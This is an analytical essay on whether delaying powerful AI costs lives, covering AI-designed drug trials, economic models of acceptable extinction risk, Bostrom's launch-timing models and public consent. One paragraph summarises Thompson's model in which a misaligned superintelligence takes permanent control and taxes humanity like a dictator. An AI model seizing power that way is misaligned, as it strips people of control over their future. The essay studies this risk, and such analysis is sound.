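The wish to keep a careful lab in the lead explains more of Anthropic's conduct than either money or the hope of cures does alone. It accounts for the secrecy, the strict biology safeguards, the worry about Altman, and the combination of fast research with calls for everyone to slow down. Anthropic also gives this explanation itself, and acting on it requires nearly everything that ordinary ambition would, including more chips, more money, better staff and a lead over rivals. Belief in the benefits and commercial motives explain OpenAI's and DeepMind's spending on medicine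 about equally well.

If labs could enforce a pause, different motives would lead them to respond to it differently. A lab moved by benefits would compare the lives lost by waiting with the lives that safer AI would save, whichever lab was ahead. A lab that wanted a careful lab in front should agree to the pause even if it let a rival with equally good safeguards catch up. If a lab kept finding fault with every agreement that would make it lose the lead, outsiders would have much better evidence of its motives than its essays provide.

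## How soon AI could cure disease, and what kind of AI it takes

A year's delay in building powerful AI leads to more deaths only if it delays cures that depend on powerful AI. Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases by about 2031 to 2036 assumes that discoveries become hospital treatments very quickly. The drugs that AI has already helped design give some idea of how long this takes, because they must pass the same trials as any other drug.

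### From target to patient

Most drugs begin with a target, usually a protein that helps to drive a disease. Chemists search for a molecule that changes what the protein does, and biologists test the best candidates in cells and animals. If one looks promising, the company asks regulators for permission to try it in people. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

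The trial figures in this table come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which credits them to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The last column is a rough judgment.

| Stage | Typical length | Share that moves on | Time AI could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | Nearly 3 years | – | Most of it |
| Tests in cells and animals | Months for many animal experiments | – | Some, if better predictions mean fewer rounds |
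| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Little |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Little |
| Phase 3: comparison with the alternative, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Some recruitment and paperwork |
| Regulator's review | About 6 months with priority | – | Some paperwork |

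The figure of nearly three years for the first stage comes from a claim by Recursion, an AI drug company. The trade publication GEN reports that Recursion took a cancer drug from a new target to a preclinical candidate in under 18 months, which its chief executive called nearly twice the industry's average speed. Working at that speed saves about a year and a half, or a tenth of a 15-year process, and even an AI that did this work instantly would save only a fifth.

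Most drugs that enter human trials fail. Multiplying the tracker's three pass rates suggests that about 6 percent get through. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* puts the overall success rate at about 10 percent and gives a much higher average for Phase 3, about 58 percent.

Reducing these failures could matter more than speeding up discovery. If one drug in three succeeded instead of one in ten, trials of the same number of drugs would produce more than three times as many treatments, even if no trial got shorter. But more of the drugs would reach Phase 3, so companies would need more patients and money for the largest trials.

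### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

Fortune (2025) reported that Boston Consulting Group had counted 75 drugs or vaccines from AI-focused biotech companies that had entered human trials. By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, is the closest to approval. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. It also completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent on a similar pill already on the market, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027.

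People disagree about how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but biologists already knew the drug's target. The company's head of research objects to calling zasocitinib the first AI-approved drug.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a better test because generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to show whether patients live longer. A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 with about 320 patients at 47 centers in China.

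Each patient in that trial will take rentosertib or a placebo for one year, but the main results are not due until about October 2029. Finding patients takes much of the extra time. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to refine an antibody for severe asthma, treated the first patient in its two Phase 3 trials in January 2026 and expects to finish enrolling patients in the first half of 2028. It needs 786 people for each trial, and a better antibody would not speed up enrollment.

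AI drug discovery has also had failures. A drug that Verge Genomics found with AI for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Recursion aimed to discover 100 drugs that would reach human trials within its first ten years, but after about ten years it had four, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Recursion shelved three drugs in 2025 to save money after a merger.

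Bilodeau reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1 but may lose this advantage later. That would make sense, because Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe, and software can help chemists avoid molecules with obvious problems. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps the patient, and even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if the target has little to do with the disease.

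There is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery, but none yet that it leads to cures. The most advanced drug treats a skin disease that is rarely fatal, so it gives little support to an argument based on the deaths caused by delay.

### Would a very good drug get through faster?

Amodei answers that very effective drugs can pass through trials quickly, as the COVID vaccines did. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that better drugs would shorten trials to about a year.

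Teslo replies that Amodei confuses the chance that a drug will work with the time it takes to run a trial. Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers can test drugs for it in a rat model that predicts human results unusually well, and about 84 percent of its Phase 3 trials succeed. But these trials enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

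Her example shows that confidence in a drug is not enough to make its trial short. But Amodei's argument is about how well a drug works, which greatly affects the size and length of a trial, even for osteoporosis. Suppose 1 percent of patients on placebo break a bone each year. A three-year trial needs about 13,000 patients, which is within Teslo's range, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that prevents 30 percent of fractures. If a drug prevented every fracture from the first day, the trial would need only about 600 patients over three years, or 13,000 patients over about two months.

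A reader who commented on Teslo's article at Asimov Press goes further, arguing that if a new drug made every patient with a chronic disease perfectly healthy within a few months, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such death, however well the drug works. If the harm takes five years to appear, a one-year trial of any size will miss it. Doctors might accept that uncertainty for a patient who would otherwise die within months, but would be much more reluctant to accept it for a pill that healthy people take for decades. The fast route therefore suits deadly diseases best, which helps Amodei's case because delay does the most harm for those diseases.

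The COVID vaccines also had advantages that most drugs lack. The virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers on placebo caught it within months, and governments paid for doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Zasocitinib is a more ordinary case. Its benefit is large and shows up within 16 weeks, but Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so it will have taken about seven years to reach the FDA's decision, close to the seven to eight years Amodei gives as typical.

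At that pace, any drug to help cure a major disease by 2036 would have to enter human trials by about 2029. If Amodei's forecast is right and trials stay this slow, early trials should start producing spectacular results within the next few years.

Aging is the hardest problem for this timetable. Researchers would have to follow many people for decades to show directly that a treatment extends life. Amodei acknowledges this and hopes for reliable biological markers of aging, which would let researchers tell within months or years whether a treatment was working. Bostrom's figure of a 1,400-year life expectancy depends on stopping aging, so the largest benefit claimed for moving faster may also take the longest to prove.

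### Who could make trials faster

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what the models can do. Two of them had made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

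On medicine, they disagree with people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly everything quickly, and with people whose only answer is that trials take years. They want to know whether drug testing could become faster, what makes it hard to test drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

Kapoor and colleagues give the prediction of a compressed century as an example of the first view, which they say often ignores organizational and regulatory obstacles. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists trials and people's habits among the limits on progress and has asked regulators to prepare for simulated evidence. They disagree more about how the obstacles will be overcome. Amodei expects AI to help find ways around most of them over time, while Kapoor and colleagues think institutions will need serious reform.

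Teslo gives an example of slow reform. A trial can finish much sooner if regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. Persuading them to accept bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years, although the science was not the main problem. Companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would help every competitor, and the approval process was long and unclear.

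Trial length also affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA relied on short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. Other differences between the cancers might explain part of that gap, but the study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner increases investment by 7 to 23 percent. If AI produced excellent drug candidates and trials stayed as they are, money would probably go first to diseases whose trials give quick results, and only later to aging.

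Some reforms need no AI. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the national regulator, which can still stop a trial that looks unsafe. Teslo's industry contacts told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews them.

### What a lag does to the cost of delay

A lag between powerful AI and cures would postpone the deaths caused by delaying AI, but it wouldn't reduce their number. Suppose powerful AI arrives in 2028 and cures follow in 2038. If AI arrives a year late and the cures do too, the people whom AI would have saved in 2038 die. At today's death rate, that is up to 62 million people.

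The time until AI cures disease matters to someone who discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a death ten years from now counts for about 74 percent as much as a death today. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by about 0.56 percentage points, instead of 0.75.

A long lag between an AI's launch and its cures also changes who has a reason to want haste. A patient expected to live two more years would gain nothing medically from launching an AI that takes ten years to produce cures, but she would still share the risk that it kills everyone. Arguments for speed often appeal to the needs of patients like her. With a long lag, most of those who would gain are people who will fall ill years from now, and some of them might prefer to wait for safer AI.

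All of this assumes that the slow steps begin only once powerful AI exists, but some could begin now. Suppose regulators need until 2035 to accept new surrogate endpoints and build larger networks of hospitals for trials, and trials then take three years. If AI would have the drugs ready by 2035 whether it was built in 2028 or 2029, cures arrive in 2038 in both cases, and the year's delay causes no additional deaths. Someone who wanted cures sooner would then do better to push regulators to move faster than to push AI labs to.

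The truth probably lies between these two cases. AI could help find surrogate endpoints and match patients to trials, so a delay in AI might also delay the reforms a little. But the usual estimate, in which each year of delay at a lab adds a full year of deaths, is an upper limit that applies only when everyone else is waiting for the lab's work.

Ordinary medical progress also reduces the number of deaths a delay would cause, though not by much. If cancer death rates keep falling by about 2 percent a year, they will be about 18 percent lower in ten years, so fewer people would die waiting for a delayed cure. The number changes little even if ordinary research would eventually find the same cure. If AI could bring a cure in 2038 and human scientists would need until 2060, a one-year delay would still make the cure too late for the people who die in 2038.

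### Specialized models or a virtual biologist

The harm from delaying frontier AI would shrink much further if medicine could advance without it. AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that it might. More than 3 million researchers now use its predictions, according to Fortune. Isomorphic Labs, which builds on that work, raised another $2.1 billion in 2026. Hassabis told Fortune that the company wants more computing power, but not as much as an AGI lab needs. In February 2026 Isomorphic's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing, and the company hoped to start human trials by the end of the year.

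The drugs now in late-stage trials also began with specialized software, and none of them needed a frontier general model. Their progress shows that specialized tools can produce good candidates, but not that general models would do worse, since a drug that scientists found with the help of a 2025 chatbot would hardly have had time to reach Phase 3.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping labs from building AI systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once. He thinks the danger comes from that combination. He would have labs build controllable, specialized tools instead, which he thinks could bring most of the benefits people want from AGI. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at its task, but it cannot do much else and does not act on its own.

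Hassabis also told The Guardian, in an interview that Fanatical Futurist (2025) reproduces, that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. This doesn't necessarily support the proposal, because a lab could keep an autonomous general system away from the public and still risk losing control of it.

Amodei argues that the large gains will come from general AI acting as a "virtual biologist" that speeds up the whole research process. He sees AlphaFold, a narrow tool, as a proof of principle.

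Whether he is right probably depends on the disease. When biologists know the target but lack a good molecule, as with psoriasis, a specialized tool may be enough. When they don't understand the cause, as with Alzheimer's, they can't learn from a protein's shape whether it is the right one to target. Someone has to form a theory, test it, notice what went wrong and try something else. That work is much closer to what Amodei describes. Since so many drugs fail in Phase 2, a system that was good at choosing targets could help more than one that designed molecules faster.

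A virtual biologist would still need data, and Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* objects that biology may not have enough high-quality data for a superintelligence to use its full abilities. Amodei's system could order its own laboratory experiments, which partly answers the objection. But Teslo points out that results in animals often do not carry over to people, so the most useful data comes from human trials. Better models need more of these trials, which take time.

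There is also some doubt about how close anyone is to building such a system. Kapoor and colleagues asked frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's group sees a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Biology has many open-ended tasks, and its experiments are slower than those in AI research, many of which run entirely on computers. The group plans to repeat the test as models improve, and the result may soon change.

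Besides building specialized tools like AlphaFold or systems far beyond today's, labs could help scientists make more use of existing general models. Pierson thinks researchers have barely begun to use these. Medicine can also achieve a lot without powerful AI. Amodei notes that deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half.

If specialized or existing AI cut death rates, that would strengthen the case for waiting. In Bostrom's basic timing model, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, halving the death rate before launch lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 15. The acceptable risk at launch falls from 19 percent to 10 percent.

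Bostrom thinks a medical breakthrough before AGI is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, since treatments from near-AGI systems would have to go through slow clinical trials. That argument also weakens the case for hurrying, because cures from AGI would have to go through trials too, unless AGI made the trials much faster.

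## How much risk the benefits could justify, and for whom

Lab leaders promise great wealth as well as cures, and someone who thinks the cures will take decades might still want to hurry for the sake of the wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how much extinction risk each benefit would justify. On most of his assumptions, longer lives justify several times as much risk as higher incomes.

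### Richer lives or longer ones

In Jones's simpler model, a planner decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. To weigh the gain against the risk, the planner needs a dollar value for a year of life. Jones uses a standard figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year, which is about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

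Call this ratio v, the yearly growth in consumption g, and the yearly chance of extinction λ. The planner should keep going as long as

g > λ · v,

which means stopping when v reaches g/λ, or 10 in this example. The ratio starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while being alive matters more.

How fast v rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they consume more. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

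| γ | Planner stops when consumption is | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If γ is 1, v rises by one each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7, so consumption must grow 55-fold for v to rise from 6 to 10. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and v reaches 10 once consumption is 57 percent higher. Macroeconomists use both values of γ. Two planners who agree about everything the AI will do can accept risks of 33 percent and 4 percent because they disagree about how much rich people gain from becoming richer.

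If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner never starts, for any of the three values of γ. Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 percent figures, so his results are more useful for comparing assumptions than for choosing a policy.

His second model describes a single decision, like Bostrom's choice between launching now and never. AI either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year instead of 2. In the most extreme case, it makes everyone infinitely rich. It may also halve the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

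| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, the well-being a person gets from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore improve a year by at most a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that improvement anyway.

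Longer life has no such ceiling, because it adds whole years instead of improving the years people already have. Jones's planner values the future in proportion to 1/(r + m), where r is the planner's discount rate and m is the death rate, both initially 1 percent. Halving the death rate raises this value from 1/0.02, or 50, to 1/0.015, or about 67. This gain justifies a 25 percent risk on its own, since a 75 percent chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50.

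The model assumes that the longer lives begin immediately. If trials and slow adoption delayed the lower death rate by ten years, the justifiable risk would fall from 25 percent to about 21 percent, and a 30-year delay would reduce it to about 15 percent. Such delays weaken the argument from cures but don't eliminate it. A lab leader who promised only abundance would have a much weaker case for taking risks, unless γ is close to 1.

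Poorer people have more to gain from growth. Suppose γ is 2 and the AI carries the 2 percent yearly risk that an average American should refuse. For someone who consumes half as much, v is only 2.5. If their consumption also grew by 10 percent a year, they would want to run the AI for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent. Jones points out that rich people and very cautious people would be much less willing to gamble.

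Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions the assumption that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity. He argues that a patient AI that wanted resources would gain more by taking part of what people produce every year, as a secure dictator taxes his subjects. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, cannot escape to a rival AI, and face an AI that cares little about the future. If he is right, extinction is less likely, but people ruled by such an AI would still have lost control permanently. The argument is weaker if the AI can produce everything it wants more efficiently without people.

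### Paying for safety

Jones acknowledges that his first paper leaves out the possibility of making AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to reduce the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to COVID, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, although he doubts that this was the ideal amount.

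A person in his model divides their income between consumption and safety, and safety spending has diminishing returns. In the main case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction, which arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

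| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations count for twice as much as present people | 29.5% |

Such a large sum is worth paying for a reduction of a third of a percentage point because, across the world's population, it would save about 28 million lives on average. By the earlier arithmetic, the same reduction would also justify delaying AI by up to about five months, even if AI would prevent every death.

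Under some reasonable assumptions, people should spend nothing to reduce the risk. In the main case, people would pay about 60 percent of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk. Jones multiplies this by the number of years available (10) and the share of the risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), and gets 3. Spending is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. If the risk were 0.1 percent, the result would be about 0.3, which is too low to justify any spending.

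Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

The weak point is that Jones has to assume how effective the spending would be, because nobody has measured it. If safety research needs time with each new model more than it needs money, a larger budget may achieve little without a slower pace. Still, his figures matter for a lab that cares about its users. If it values each of their lives at the standard $10 million when it adds up the benefits of a cure, it should use the same value when it decides how much to spend on safety. Jones thinks labs left to themselves will almost certainly produce an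 inefficient result, because so much of the danger falls on other people. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

Jones's models treat life without AI as safe from extinction. If current technology is already dangerous, staying at that level also carries risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that faster growth can then reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

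Suppose a stage of technology carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and the next stage is safe, perhaps because it brings much better defenses against engineered viruses. If people take 20 years to pass through the dangerous stage, the total risk is about 18 percent. If they take 10 years, it is about 10 percent. Staying in the dangerous stage would be the worst choice, since a constant yearly risk makes extinction certain in the end.

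Growth also leads people to give up more income for safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, under good policy, this can make the yearly risk rise at first and then fall. In one of their examples, skipping ten years of the dangerous period raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If doubling the speed of development doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, because the dangerous period is half as long. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because labs skip tests, the total risk doubles. In that case, stopping completely is the safest choice. A good policy response can still make faster growth safer in some of these cases, but they doubt that it would do so in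 every plausible model.

Much of the worry about frontier labs is that rushing makes each step more dangerous, so the second case probably fits them better. The favorable result also assumes that all technology speeds up together. A lab that accelerates AI alone may get ahead of defenses and regulation, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which growth that outpaces safety reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. They add that they are not arguing against strict rules on the use of risky technology, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing such rules sooner. Their argument therefore doesn't support Andreessen's manifesto if it is read as a case against such rules.

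Trammell and Aschenbrenner strengthened their conclusion in a December 2025 version, finding that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one for a lab finishing its next model a few months sooner.

### Sixteen months or ten million years

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether civilization survives in the long run, which matters most to someone who counts future generations. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many future lives could be lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose the chance of more than 10 trillion lives.

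Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would waste all of it. On this view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion.

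For people alive today, the same percentage point is worth a delay of only about 16 months if AI would prevent every death. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 7 million, although both could be based on the same forecast about AI. They differ because the impersonal view, unlike the person-affecting view, counts possible future people.

Bostrom wrote in his 2003 essay that someone who takes the person-affecting view should emphasize speed, provided that people now alive have some chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. His 2026 paper works out this case in detail, so he did not need to change his mind about the facts to write it.

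The figure of 10 million years assumes that future people matter, that creating additional happy people is good, and that a life in the distant future counts about as much as one today. Bostrom says that some discounting of the future would not change his conclusion, but a constant yearly discount could change it completely. If the value of a good future fell by 1 percent with each year of delay, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year.

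In one of Jones's calculations, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, cutting the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent, as Bostrom's essay would suggest. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the same cut raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because every future generation would live longer too. This result depends on Jones's planner having to choose between AI now and no AI ever. If a safer launch 20 years later would give nearly all those generations the same long lives, someone who cared about them would wait.

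Most people probably care somewhat about future generations, but not as much about trillions of possible people as about their own families. Even modest concern for future generations greatly lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay. If only people now alive counted, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. That figure would fall to 0.37 if the survival of future generations counted as much as the lives of everyone now alive, and to 0.075 if it counted nine times as much.

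One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper suggested another measure, which is how much of their own life expectancy people would give up to protect future generations. Suppose they would give up a tenth. In Bostrom's basic timing model, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch would lengthen from 9.4 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

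### Killing 97 percent of people

A reader on LessWrong raised another objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk in his model to stand for the share of people who would die at launch. His now-or-never model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. In the second case, the other 3 percent, about 250 million people, would live for 1,400 years.

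Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous. Yet its survivors could still have children and carry on what people value, so anyone who cared even slightly about future generations should think the first deal is worse. The reader concludes that anyone who rejects the second deal should also reject the first. The objection applies to lower risks too. Launching at a 19 percent risk would be like killing 1.6 billion people so that everyone else could live longer.

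Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models include some of what it leaves out. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. Finally, the second deal would give people very unequal fates, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

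The deals do differ in equality, but it is hard to see why a disaster would be more acceptable because nobody survived it. The distinction between killing and allowing is a better defense for a government that declines to ban AI than for a lab. A company that launched a system it believed had a 19 percent chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to advance.

Jones makes the same assumption in his models, where a 10 percent chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people feel extinction would be worse, and that taking this into account could lower the risks his planner accepts.

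Another reader asked Bostrom to imagine that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. If only the well-being of existing people counts, this would hardly be a loss, yet the reader was confident that almost any politician would call it catastrophic. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on the distant future than on their present citizens, and often leave debts for later generations to pay. The reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That reply seems right, and the earlier figures show how much even a little concern for future people can matter.

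Bostrom sees the person-affecting view as only one component of ethics and compares moral reasoning to a parliament in which several theories have seats. He points out that his older papers explored the implications of the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave. This is a fair defense of studying the question. But he also writes, without qualification, that building superintelligence is like risky surgery, and a reader who skips the definitions could easily take that for his overall judgment.

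Haggstrom doesn't accept the defense. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now and which to put off, especially since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the later analysis is published.

### Who would agree to the risk

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree before anyone builds superintelligence would amount to a ban, but he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent.

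Haggstrom expects that an average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even a 1 percent chance. A defender of Bostrom might answer that people are confused about what they want and would choose the longer life if they thought about it. Haggstrom calls this a kind of paternalism. He objects to paternalism that exposes everyone to a high risk of death for their own good, though not to all paternalism.

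His prediction is only a guess, and people's reaction to a strange question may be a poor guide to what they would choose if they were ill. Many people who don't want to live to 1,000 accept dangerous treatment for cancer. But they accept that danger for themselves, and most would presumably hesitate if the treatment could also kill their children.

Haggstrom is particularly worried about how Amodei will respond to Bostrom's argument. He thinks Amodei is intelligent enough to see its weaknesses but has strong motives to overlook them, probably glory and ambition more than money. In September 2026, after Haggstrom wrote this, Amodei called for a slower pace, which counts somewhat against this worry. But anyone who wants to build superintelligence still has a reason to like an argument that building it soon will save lives.

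Even if everyone answered honestly and cared only about their own survival, they would disagree. The table applies Bostrom's timing rule to people with different life expectancies, again assuming a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
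| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

A 30-year-old with a fatal illness belongs near the top of the table with the very old, while her healthy twin belongs near the bottom. A launch early enough to suit the ill twin would expose the healthy one to a large risk, and waiting for a date that suited the healthy twin would be fatal for the ill one. Most people are neither very old nor seriously ill, so a majority vote would probably favor waiting, but the vote would not make the decision any better for those who died in the meantime.

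People also care about one another. A grandmother with ten years left might accept a 48 percent risk for herself, but the same rule gives only 11 percent for a grandson with 70 years left. Bostrom says that concern for children favors a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one. These concerns need not cancel out, because many people would refuse to endanger a child to extend a parent's life, and many parents would not allow it.

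Polls provide some evidence of what people want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC survey of American adults published in October 2026, makes it hard to claim that the American public has agreed to the present pace. The survey did not cover the rest of the world, where about 96 percent of the people who would share the risk live. Someone might also think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or scams, without having any view on extinction. That person might still want a cure for cancer enough to accept a small risk of disaster.

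A more useful poll would describe the choice. It could ask people whether they would accept a five-year delay that cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 10 to 5 percent, if up to 310 million people whom AI could have saved would die during the wait. The answers would show whether people accept that trade, but not whether the estimates behind it are accurate. The poll also could not include the people who would be born only if humanity survived.
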